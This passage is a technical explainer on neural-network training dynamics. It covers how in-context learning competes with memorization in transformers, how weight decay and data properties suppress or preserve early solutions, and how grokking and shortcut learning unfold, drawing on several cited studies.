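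Suppose first that the MLP cannot memorize anything, because the items are new at every step. Then $c_1$ stays at 1/2. Integrating from $\beta_0$ to infinity gives the time at which ICL appears:

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

The integral's upper limit can be infinity because the final rise takes almost no time. For $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, the formula gives about 251 units of time. Each unit corresponds to a fixed but unknown number of training steps, so only comparisons between these times are meaningful. Solving the two equations numerically with $c_2 = 1/2$ gives a time about 10% longer.

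The same solution shows how little is visible during the wait:

| Share of the wait that has passed | $w$ | $\beta$ | Attention on the matching item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 3.8% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.32 | 22% |

The last row is approximate, because the equations assume that $e^\beta$ is much smaller than $N$. When 90% of the wait is over, attention raises the average score for the right label by only about 0.06, which moves the probability of a right answer from 50% to between 51% and 52%. Accuracy on new items has barely changed by then, although $\beta$ and $w$ have been growing the whole time.

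### Memorization slows in-context learning by using up the loss

The MLP and the attention layer add their scores, and they compete only through their shared loss. Once the MLP predicts the right label with high probability, little error is left for attention to reduce, so attention's gradient shrinks. The factor $c_1$ in front of both growth equations represents this effect.

Since $c_1$ multiplies both equations, it changes how fast $w$ and $\beta$ move but hardly affects the path they follow. It is therefore convenient to think of a clock for the attention layer, whose reading after training time $t$ is

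$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$$

While the MLP is at chance, $c_1$ is 1/2 and the clock runs at the same rate as training time. When the MLP gives the right label with an average probability of 90%, $c_1$ is 0.1 and the clock runs at a fifth of that rate. At 99%, it runs at a fiftieth. The network acquires ICL when the clock reaches $N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$, the same number as before.

If the MLP memorizes fast enough, the clock may never get there. The total reading over unlimited training, $I_K(\infty)$, serves as a measure of memorization time, and the condition for ICL to appear is

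$$t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$$

With $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, the clock must reach 251 for ICL to appear. If memorizing the dataset stops the clock at 200, the network never acquires ICL, however long training continues, but it does acquire ICL if the clock would stop at 300.

Before that point, the MLP affects attention, but attention has almost no effect on the MLP because the attention term in the loss is scaled by $1/N$. The MLP therefore memorizes as if it were alone. Afterwards the direction of influence reverses, because attention removes most of the loss and this greatly slows memorization.

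The inequality covers both explanations of the threshold. If the MLP has too little capacity for the dataset, $c_1$ never reaches zero, $I_K$ grows without limit, and the network always acquires ICL eventually. If the MLP can store everything and $I_K(\infty)$ is finite, the outcome depends on the relative speeds of memorization and ICL acquisition (a kinetic competition).

Skewed data can also make $I_K$ grow without limit. If an item's frequency falls in proportion to one over its rank, or more slowly, rare items that the network has not memorized dominate the loss and leave a gradient for ICL. With a steeper skew, a few common items make up most of the data, and the network can memorize them quickly. This would fit the Omniglot runs with frequency proportional to one over rank squared, in which ICL never appeared.

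### The memorization law and the diversity threshold

The theory does not say how $I_K(\infty)$ depends on the number of items, and Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory of MLPs that did. So they measured it. They trained the MLP by itself to memorize between 500 and 50,000 items and tracked the average probability of a wrong label. It fell fast enough for $I_K(\infty)$ to be finite over this range, and the total followed a power law:

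$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{0.7}$$

Memorizing ten times as many items takes about 5 times as long, and memorizing a hundred times as many takes about 25 times as long. The time also stays finite well past the threshold of about 10,000, which counts against the storage explanation for this network.

At the threshold, memorization takes exactly as long as ICL. Setting $K^{0.7}$ proportional to $N e^{-\beta_0}$ gives

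$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7}\,e^{-\beta_0/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}\,e^{-1.43\beta_0}$$

Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. If the threshold is 10,000 items at $N = 100$, it should be about 27,000 at $N = 200$ and 3,700 at $N = 50$. In a longer context, the matching item makes up a smaller part of the attention output at the start of training, which delays ICL and gives memorization more time. The theory can't predict the threshold's absolute value because it doesn't determine the constant factor.

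### Small differences in starting weights change the outcome

The starting value $\beta_0$ appears in an exponent, so modest differences in it matter. For $N = 100$, the formulas give:

| Starting value $\beta_0$ | $t_{\text{ICL}}$ | Threshold $K^*$ relative to $\beta_0 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 413 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 251 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 152 | 0.49 |

Moving $\beta_0$ from −0.5 to 0.5 shortens the wait by a factor of 2.7 and lowers the threshold by a factor of about 4. For datasets in this range, two networks with the same architecture and data can end up with different solutions because their random starting weights differ.

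Starting $w$ at 0.5 instead of zero also shortens the wait, by about 30% according to the more general formula. A different approximation applies if $\beta_0$ is strongly negative. In that case, $w$ first settles at $e^\beta/c_2$, and then $w$ and $\beta$ slowly increase together. The wait grows as $N e^{-2\beta_0}$, so it is even more sensitive to $\beta_0$.

If $\beta_0$ is normally distributed across networks, the waiting times have a long tail. With a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the slowest 2.5% of networks take at least 2.7 times as long as the median, even on unlimited fresh data. A researcher who trained only one or two networks could easily mistake a slow start for an inability to learn.

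### Six tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy then tested six predictions on the original transformer, which does not force the two parts to be independent or reduce attention to two numbers.

The main test was how the threshold $K^*$ grows with context length $N$. They trained networks with many combinations of $N$ and $K$ and located $K^*$ for each $N$ by fitting an S-shaped curve to ICL accuracy. The predicted relationship was $K^* \propto N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent was 1.41. This is a demanding test, because the 0.7 behind the prediction came from separate experiments on MLPs that had no context at all. The result is also evidence against a pure storage limit, since there is no obvious reason for such a limit to depend on context length. But any race in which ICL takes a time proportional to $N$ and memorization one proportional to $K^{0.7}$ would give the same exponent,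 so the test provides little evidence about the details of $w$ and $\beta$.

Two more tests measured how long ICL takes to acquire. To prevent memorization, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the whole dataset at every training step, and they counted ICL as acquired when accuracy passed 95%. They ran roughly a hundred random seeds for each context length. As predicted, the median time rose in proportion to $N$, and the distribution of times had a long tail at each length. Both results broadly held in a two-layer transformer too.

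The model predicts that, near the threshold, most networks will either acquire ICL early or never acquire it. The reading on the attention layer's clock rises at full speed early on, then levels off as the MLP memorizes. A network that needs a reading well below the plateau reaches it during the early climb, while one that needs a reading above the plateau never reaches it. Only networks in a narrow band just below the plateau should acquire ICL late. Of about 250 networks trained on 9,666 items, some acquired ICL early, others had not acquired it after about 450,000 steps, and few fell in between. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, later found the same two-peaked pattern in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains (random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before).

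The fifth prediction links the network's losses on the two tests after ICL has appeared. When the context contains a copy of the target, the loss is about $e^{-w}$. When it doesn't, attention settles on whichever item is most similar, and that item's label is right only half the time. The loss is then close to zero when the label is right and about $w$ when it is wrong, or $w/2$ on average. Eliminating $w$ gives

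$$L_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac12 \ln L_{\text{ICL}}$$

At $w = 6$, for example, the ICL loss is about 0.0025 and the IWL loss is 3, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The network has learned to copy a label with great confidence even when there is no correct label to copy. Once ICL has faded and the network has memorized the data, the same relation should hold with the two losses exchanged. In runs where ICL appeared and later faded, the measured losses closely matched these curves. The formula has no adjustable constants, so the match is good evidence that the scores are separate and add together, at least in this network.

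The last test put exactly 50 labels of each kind in every context, which removed the majority-label information that starts the process. The attention term in the loss becomes $-\frac{c_1}{N} w(e^\beta - 1)$, and $w = \beta = 0$ is now a saddle point. Close to it, training moves towards ICL if $w + \beta$ starts above zero and away from it if $w + \beta$ starts below. In the second case, $w$ and $\beta$ both become negative, so attention avoids the matching item and the network reverses the labels it reads. This helps slightly because the wrong label has a 50 to 49 majority among the other 99 labels, but it helps much less than finding the match.

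The transformer did fail much more often on balanced data. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks for each value of $K$ and counted a network as successful if its final ICL accuracy was above 75%. The threshold rose greatly, and even with 31,336 items, about three times the usual threshold, many networks never acquired ICL. Some stalled at intermediate accuracy. This is a much more direct test of the growth equation for $w$ than the threshold exponent is. It also shows that ICL can depend on a statistical accident of the training data that has little to do with the skill itself.

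### The exponent 0.7 is a measurement

The growth equations, the formula for $t_{\text{ICL}}$ and the condition for ICL to appear are all derived, with approximations, from the reduced model. The value 0.7 is not derived from the model and describes one kind of MLP, trained with one optimizer on random items, so the predicted threshold exponent of 1.43 is limited to the same setting.

Training time scaled differently in other memorization experiments. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on up to 50,000 pictures of random pixels with arbitrary labels. To reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ pictures, a network needed $a + b/n$ passes through the data, with $a$ about 29 and $b$ about 75,000. By this formula, going from 3,125 to 50,000 pictures cuts the number of passes from about 53 to 31. Sixteen times as many pictures therefore take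 about nine times as many steps, whereas $K^{0.7}$ would give seven.

The agreement is fairly close over that range, but the two formulas differ for larger datasets. In Attri and Guth's formula, the number of passes can't fall below $a$, so total training time eventually grows in direct proportion to the size of the dataset. When they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, the saving disappeared for the larger sets of random pictures, and those networks did not finish memorizing within 100 passes.

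Why would unrelated items help each other at all? Attri and Guth leave this open. A partial answer for transformers comes from Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, who trained networks on random strings of 100 bits and then swapped in a completely new set. Accuracy dropped to chance and recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. They trace part of the speed-up to attention heads that learn a reusable way of presenting any string to the MLP. That can't explain the 0.7 in the earlier work, because the MLPs there had no attention layer. (An exponent of about 0.7 also appears in the newer experiments, but it describes how the number of presentations a string needs falls with its frequency rank, which is a different quantity.)

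Memorization time can also grow faster than the dataset. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) measured an exponent of about 1.14 for small diffusion models that learned binary pixel patterns. With 1.14 in place of 0.7, doubling the context length would raise $K^*$ by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 2.7. The reasoning behind the threshold would still hold, but predicting it for a new network would require measuring that network's exponent.

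In one setting, theory can predict how much data each solution needs. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study documents whose words all come from one of $D$ topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities for $V$ words. A network can store all the topics, or it can predict the next word from how often each word has occurred in the document so far. Storing the topics requires more training words than there are topic probabilities, roughly $D \times V$. With 512 topics and 32 words, that is about 16,000. The data needed to learn the counting solution does not depend on $D$. Above a certain number of topics, the network therefore learns to count first and stores the topics later. Results from trained one-layer transformers agreed with these scales without any fitted constants.

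In this theory, the resources needed for storage grow in proportion to $D$, so the exponent is 1. This doesn't contradict the 0.7, because Cagnetta and Christensen measure how much data a learner needs, while Nguyen and Reddy measure training time on a fixed set of items.

### The wait for ICL need not grow in proportion to context length

The other half of the threshold formula, $t_{\text{ICL}} \propto N$, has a firmer basis. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different task, in which only one element of a sequence matters. Its simplified model also reduces to two numbers that reinforce each other, one for attention and one for the weights that use the attended input. The initial plateau in this model lasts for a time proportional to sequence length, apart from a logarithmic factor.

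But the proportionality did not hold for all their transformers. On a recall task in which a two-layer network had to find a key among several key-value pairs and output its value, the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the network has to learn two attention patterns together, one to connect each key with its value and one to find the right key. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, each item is already joined to its label, so a single matching step is enough, which may be why even their two-layer network followed the linear rule. If a task combined the exponent of 2.25 with memorization time growing as $K^{0.7}$, the threshold would rise about ninefold each time the context doubled. Replacing Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, with plain stochastic gradient descent made the plateau longer and more sensitive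 to the difficulty of the task.

### When the two parts are not independent

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) objects that this kind of analysis assumes competition without explaining where it comes from. The objection is only partly fair, because if two parts add their scores, the competition follows from their shared loss, and the factor $c_1$ shows how. However, Nguyen and Reddy do assume that the network contains two such parts.

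That assumption fails in the two-layer attention-only network in which Singh and colleagues found their hybrid solution in 2025. In that network, ICL and the hybrid used nearly the same second layer and differed mainly in the first. To test whether this sharing affected learning, the researchers trained the network on data with labels that changed from one sequence to the next, so that only ICL could work. The network stayed on a long plateau. When they copied in the second layer from a run that had ended with the hybrid solution and kept it fixed, the network learned ICL quickly.

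In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a rival solution can only delay ICL, because $c_1$ can only fall as the MLP memorizes. In the network with shared parts, the partly developed rival helped ICL to appear. In both accounts, though, a fully developed rival hinders ICL. Singh and colleagues first trained the network on data that only the hybrid could solve, then switched to data that allowed both solutions. ICL still appeared briefly if the switch came early, but never appeared if the hybrid had already formed.

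## Why must the early solution be suppressed?

When two solutions learn from the same error, the slower one can't take over just by growing for longer, as the example of two rival pathways showed. The same is true of two contributions, $a$ and $b$, that grow at speeds $k_a = 4$ and $k_b = 1$ towards a combined output of 1, leaving an error of $r = 1 - a - b$. If both start at 0.01, $a$ grows as the fourth power of $b$, and training ends near $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.03$.

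### Decay can reverse the result

Now let each contribution also decay at its own rate:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(k_a r - d_a), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b\,(k_b r - d_b)$$

Early in training, the error $r$ is close to 1, so each contribution grows at a rate of about $k - d$. Later, a contribution keeps growing only while $r$ is above $d/k$, its break-even point.

| | $k$ | $d$ | Early growth rate, $k-d$ | Break-even error, $d/k$ |
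|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

By time 3, $a$ is about 0.86 and $b$ is still below 0.04. The error is now near 0.1, where $a$ stays level but $b$ can still grow. As $b$ grows, it reduces the error below 0.1, and $a$ starts to shrink. $b$ overtakes $a$ at about time 36, and by time 57 $a$ is back to its starting value. In the end, $b$ is 0.98 and the error is 0.02.

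Decay first keeps $a$ from eliminating all of the error, and the remaining error lets $b$ grow. Decay then shrinks $a$. If both decay rates are ten times smaller, $b$ still overtakes $a$, but about ten times later.

Decay doesn't always favour the slower solution, though. If both contributions decayed at a rate of 0.02, the break-even error of $a$ would be 0.005 and $a$ would win permanently. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so it favours the slower solution only if that solution gets more output from the same amount of weight and is slow for some other reason, such as a smaller initial size or several parts that must develop together.

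Equations like these come from ecology, where they describe species competing for food. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, applied the analogy to small networks that learned modular addition under strong weight decay. These networks place the numbers around circles, and at the start of training they contain a weak version of every possible circle. Only three to five circles survived, while the rest decayed to almost nothing. Circles that began larger or had a higher growth rate in the first few steps were more likely to survive. The circles are mathematically equivalent, so presumably none has a much lower break-even point, and an early lead matters a lot. However, the ecological equations overfitted the measurements, and a simpler linear equation worked better. The two-contribution example therefore illustrates the logic but does not model a real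 network.

### How in-context learning fades in the minimal model

Nguyen and Reddy's model of in-context learning (ICL) has the same structure, with attention as the fast part and the memorizing MLP as the slow one. Once the network has acquired ICL, attention finds the matching example almost perfectly and adds a score of $w$ to the right label. The loss is then approximately $c_3 e^{-w}$. Here $c_3$ is the average of $e^{-\phi}$ over the training items, and $\phi$ is the MLP's own score for the right label. It starts at about 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes. With a penalty of $\lambda_w w^2/2$ on $w$, gradient descent gives

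$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3 e^{-w} - \lambda_w w$$

Without the penalty, the right-hand side is always positive, so $w$ keeps growing, though at a decreasing rate, and ICL never fades, no matter how well the MLP has memorized the data.

With the penalty, $w$ settles where the two terms balance, at $w e^w = c_3/\lambda_w$. The solution is

$$w = W(c_3/\lambda_w)$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $x e^x$. Memorization is slow enough for $w$ to follow this balance point as $c_3$ falls. For $\lambda_w = 0.001$, the formula gives:

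| $c_3$ | MLP's score $\phi$, if equal for all items | ICL's score $w$ | Loss without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.25 | 0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.39 | 0.0034 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.75 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.57 | 0.0006 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

The MLP's score overtakes ICL's when $c_3$ is about 0.05. Loss necessarily falls throughout, because it equals $\lambda_w w$ at the balance point.

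The factor $e^{-w}$ also multiplies the MLP's gradient, which is why the process takes so long. At $w = 5.25$ the factor is about 0.005, so ICL slows memorization roughly 190-fold without stopping it. As $w$ falls, the factor rises and memorization speeds up again, so the fading reinforces itself.

ICL is mostly gone once $c_3$ is about as small as $\lambda_w$. In Nguyen and Reddy's simulations, the MLP pushed $c_3$ below 0.00001, so even a fairly weak penalty would eventually be enough. Their default weight decay was only $10^{-10}$, and they raised it to 0.001 on the model's two attention parameters to see fading in a reasonable time. In the full transformer, stronger decay on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner, but when the decay was too strong, the network never acquired ICL.

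### Weight decay can also preserve in-context learning

The 2023 Omniglot experiments by Singh and colleagues seem to contradict this. In-context learning (ICL) faded in their networks even without weight decay, and a strong enough L2 penalty on the whole network seemed to stop the fading. In-weights learning (IWL) declined somewhat instead. Singh and colleagues concluded that ICL needs smaller weights than IWL. With penalties above 0.0001, ICL faded again, but IWL never developed either, so the penalty was probably too strong for both.

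Much of the conflict goes away when one looks at which weights the penalty covers. Singh and colleagues also tried penalizing one part of the network at a time:

- With a penalty on the attention layers only, ICL still faded, which agrees with Nguyen and Reddy.
- With a penalty on the MLP layers or the image encoder, the fading was milder.

The minimal model is consistent with the milder fading, because a penalty on the MLP limits how far $c_3$ can fall. If the penalty stops $c_3$ at 0.1, for example, $w$ stays at 3.39 and ICL survives. A penalty on the whole network discourages both solutions, so the outcome depends on which one needs more weight. Storing 1,600 labels plausibly takes more weight than one matching rule, so a uniform penalty would penalize memorization more.

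This reconciliation is an inference from two different setups. Nguyen and Reddy suggest only that a global penalty's effects on separate parts of the network are hard to disentangle. For instance, the attention output may pass through the MLP, in which case a penalty on the MLP slows both solutions.

It also leaves part of the conflict unexplained. ICL faded on Omniglot with no penalty on any weights, and without a penalty, nothing in the minimal model can make $w$ shrink.

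### Suppression by the rival solution

One possible reason is that the two solutions compete for space inside the network. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that ICL peaked higher and declined more gently in networks with wider embeddings, the lists of numbers that carry information between layers. To check whether extra width simply made ICL better, they also trained networks on data that only one of the solutions could solve. Width consistently improved IWL in these tests but did not consistently improve ICL. Reduced competition is therefore the likelier explanation for the gentler decline, although the evidence is indirect.

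Two solutions can also need the same component in different states. In the two-layer network from 2025, the first-layer attention heads that ICL relied on changed their role as the hybrid solution took over. Singh and colleagues represent this conflict by adding the term $\alpha\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2$ to a toy model's loss, where $\mathbf a$ belongs only to ICL and $\mathbf d$ only to its rival. For $\mathbf a$, this term works like weight decay at a rate proportional to $\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2$, so it becomes strong only once $\mathbf d$ has grown.

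A gate may also suppress the early solution, as researchers have proposed for transformers trained on Markov chains. If a gate divides a total weight of one between two parts, raising one part's share lowers the other's. The early solution then no longer controls the output but may remain intact inside the network, whereas weight decay destroys it.

### Cleanup in grokking

Grokking offers the most direct view of weight decay removing an early solution. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues could measure the memorized answers separately, because the general mechanism used only five frequencies (five of the possible circles). They deleted those frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training data again. This "excluded loss" shows roughly how well the network could do from memory. With weight decay, training went through three phases:

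1. Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss both fell as the network memorized.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training loss stayed flat while excluded loss rose. The total squared weight fell, and performance on unseen sums was still poor.
3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the cleanup phase, the total squared weight dropped sharply and so did the loss on unseen sums.

The rise in excluded loss means that the memorized answers were already contributing less to the network's performance on the training data thousands of epochs before it generalized. Excluded loss is an imperfect measure, because the memorized answers may also use some of the deleted frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same sequence in networks that learned group operations (rules for combining elements such as rotations) and also attributes the removal of the memorized solution to weight decay.

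In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general mechanism did not form. We would expect this from the two-contribution example, because a memorizer that doesn't decay removes the error that the general mechanism would otherwise learn from. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay in some of Nanda and colleagues' runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

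If decay drives the takeover, its strength should set the timing. In *Omnigrok*, a 2022 study of grokking, the predicted time to generalize is inversely proportional to weight decay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) provides a good test, with networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together:

| Weight decay | Steps until addition generalized | Decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
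| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 0 | never | |

The product is nearly constant from 0.1 to 0.5, as predicted. Going from 0.5 to 1.0 helped much less than predicted.

Stronger decay can even prevent grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that very small networks learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 90% of runs with a decay of 0.1 and in none with a decay of 1.0. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that an intermediate value worked best. For one MLP, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing shrank from about 220,000 steps to 25,000 as decay rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, but the benefit did not continue at higher values.

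### Grokking without weight decay

The results at zero decay are less consistent. The modulo-10 networks still grokked in 20% of runs, but in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five runs on addition modulo 31 generalized within 15,000 epochs.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors explain many of the failures. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its output scores, which leaves its answers unchanged. Eventually the score for the right answer is so far above the others that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. This happens because, in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives 1. The loss on that example becomes zero, the gradient for the right answer vanishes, and learning stalls.

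Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance on unseen data then grokked without weight decay, while their total weight increased substantially. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalized quickly, without the long period of overfitting.

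Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking, and a run that fails without it is weaker evidence for suppression than it seems. It is less clear whether suppression itself is necessary. The total weight can rise whether the memorized part shrinks, stays the same or grows more slowly than the general part. Cross-entropy loss also never reaches exactly zero except through rounding, so a slower solution always has some error left to grow on. If the relative speeds of the two parts stay the same, the slower one can't catch up, because the shrinking error slows both equally. But a slower part that speeds up late in training could overtake the other without suppression, and the two-contribution example excludes this only because it assumes fixed speeds.

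Weight decay may also affect whether the general solution lasts. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes an MLP that grokked without weight decay and later lost its ability to generalize. In the same setup with a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy on unseen data stayed stable.

### Training examples on which the solutions disagree

The data can suppress an early solution too, if that solution gets some training examples wrong. Suppose a shortcut feature points to the right label in 90% of examples and a core feature does so in all of them. Labels and features are +1 or −1, and the output is the core feature times $c$ plus the shortcut times $s$. With squared error, the best value of $s$ for a given $c$ is

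$$s = 0.8\,(1 - c)$$

A network that learns the shortcut first will raise $s$ to 0.8, then reduce it to zero as $c$ approaches 1. The 10% of examples on which the features disagree are enough to cause this reduction without weight decay.

With cross-entropy, by contrast, the best $s$ is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ when $c$ is zero, and it falls only to $\tfrac12 \ln 9 \approx 1.1$ however large $c$ becomes. The gradient on $s$ also shrinks as $c$ grows, so $s$ may never fall that far. Once $c$ exceeds $s$, the core feature determines every answer, but the shortcut remains in the network. Here the slower solution does take over by outgrowing the faster one, because the shortcut alone cannot remove all the errors.

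*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports this kind of retention in two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy. In one task, the core feature was whether an even or odd number of ten inputs were negative, and it determined the label. The shortcut was the same property of four other inputs, and it matched the label 90% of the time. The networks learned the shortcut first, and separate neurons learned the core feature later. Almost all the shortcut neurons kept responding to the shortcut, and the weights connecting them to the output stayed stable, especially when the shortcut matched the label more often. The core feature eventually became dominant even when the shortcut matched 99% of the time, but a strong shortcut delayed this considerably.

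Retraining only the last layer, on data where the shortcut was right at most half the time, reduced the weights from the shortcut neurons. Someone has to do this deliberately, and it requires knowing what the shortcut is.

### Shortcuts that are never removed

If the shortcut is right on every training example, the network may never learn the slower feature. Once a network classifies an example confidently with one feature, that example contributes almost no gradient for learning another. This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, light intensity indicated whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the network did not learn the animals' features.

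*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler example, with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training didn't help, nor did weight decay, dropout or a different optimizer.

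The paper also proves a version of this for a linearized network with two coupled features of different strengths. Making the stronger feature stronger lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem describes the optimum of an objective that already includes weight decay, so training longer would not change the result. In this model, a strong feature produces more output per unit of weight, so the network learns it faster and needs less weight to keep it. Weight decay therefore favours a shortcut that uses the strong feature and can't remove it.

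The same paper replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output scores, which can work where weight decay fails. In the linearized model, this method, called spectral decoupling, removes the coupling between the features. In the two-class example, it kept the response to the horizontal coordinate small, and the network learned the curved boundary.

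## Does speed or capacity decide the outcome?

A network trained on diverse data may generalize because it lacks the capacity to memorize all of it, or because it learns the general solution before it memorizes. Both explanations predict that generalization replaces memorization as diversity rises, so final accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ for longer training. If the network lacks capacity, it will never memorize the data, but if it was only slow to memorize, it eventually will, and its general solution may then turn out to be temporary.

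The test for distinguishing speed from capacity is whether the total memorization time $I_K(\infty)$ is finite, as it was in Nguyen and Reddy's network. An infinite total would have been harder to interpret, because slow convergence can cause one even when the network has enough capacity. For example, if the average probability of a wrong label fell in proportion to $1/t$, the total would grow without limit even though the network would eventually learn every label. Nguyen and Reddy leave open whether capacity matters in other networks.

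Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations in a single transformer, at different levels of diversity.

### Four ways to predict the next state

In the task from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), a network learns to predict each next state in sequences generated by Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and a table of the probabilities of moving between them. The researchers draw $K$ random tables before training and keep them fixed. They sample a new sequence from one of these $K$ chains for every training example.

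Gibson and colleagues used sequences of up to 256 states and a transformer with two layers, each containing an attention block and an MLP. Such a network can use four strategies:

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which states follow which |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalizes** | 1-Gen: predicts each state in proportion to how often it has appeared | 2-Gen: predicts each state in proportion to how often it has followed the current one |
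| **Memorizes** | 1-Mem: uses state frequencies to recognize the stored chain, then applies its table | 2-Mem: uses transitions to recognize the stored chain, then applies its table |

The ideal version of 2-Gen gives state $j$ the probability $(m_j + 1)/(n + 10)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier transitions from the current state and $m_j$ is the number of those that went to $j$. If 11 of 30 earlier transitions from the current state went to state 7, 2-Gen gives state 7 a probability of 12/40, or 30%.

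With unlimited memory, 2-Mem has the lowest training loss of the four strategies, because recognizing one of $K$ known chains takes less evidence than estimating a whole table. With 128 chains, 2-Mem is close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to become comparable. But only the generalizing strategies work on chains outside the training set.

### Telling the strategies apart

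To find out which strategy the network was using, Gibson and colleagues compared its predicted probabilities with those of the four ideal predictors, on both training chains and new ones. Its predictions were almost always close to those of one of the four. Its training loss also plateaued near the losses of these predictors.

Attention patterns provided a check from inside the network:

- In 2-Gen and 2-Mem, the first attention layer focuses on the preceding state, which gives the network information about pairs.
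- In 2-Gen, the second layer then focuses on the states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state. This two-step mechanism is known as an induction head.
- In 2-Mem, the second layer instead spreads its attention over the whole sequence.
- In 1-Gen and 1-Mem, the first layer spreads its attention broadly, so only the outputs can separate these two.

An experiment on 2-Mem confirmed that the network was recalling stored chains. In 2-Mem, the second attention layer averages information about all the pairs into one vector that identifies the chain. The researchers took this vector from a sequence generated by chain A and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from chain B. The network then applied A's transition table to B's current state.

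The order in which the strategies appeared depended on $K$:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, later 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 (estimated) | 1-Gen, then 2-Gen, which stays |

According to Gibson and colleagues, speed determines whether 2-Gen or memorization develops first, and capacity determines which of them can reach the lower loss in the end. The one that develops first changes at the lower threshold, $K_1^*$, and the one that can reach the lower loss changes at the upper threshold, $K_2^*$.

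*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports the same three patterns across several tasks: immediate memorization at low diversity, temporary generalization at moderate diversity, and generalization that often lasts throughout training at high diversity. The last pattern is ambiguous because a network still generalizing when training stops might have memorized later.

### Why the lower threshold depends on speed

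Memorization takes longer when there are more chains to learn. But once $K$ is above the lower threshold, 2-Gen appears after about the same number of steps regardless of $K$.

Gibson and colleagues explain the timing of 2-Gen with a simplified transformer that has attention layers but no MLPs. Its two attention layers must learn to work together because each is almost useless without the other. Small statistical accidents in the data start this learning. For instance, a random chain is slightly more likely than expected to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which pushes the first layer to attend to the preceding state. As their theory predicted, removing this accident from the data made attention to the preceding state grow with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it.

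These accidents don't depend on how many chains the training set contains, but they get weaker in longer sequences. If the network predicts only the last state, the training time before 2-Gen appears grows roughly as $N/\log N$, so increasing $N$ from 256 to 512 states makes it about 1.8 times as long. This formula matched simulations with plain gradient descent, but it leaves out the effects of the more elaborate optimizer and position encoding used in the main experiments.

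To explain why the faster strategy wins, Gibson and colleagues imagine a gate that divides the prediction between two parts of the network:

$$p = g\,p_a + (1-g)\,p_b$$

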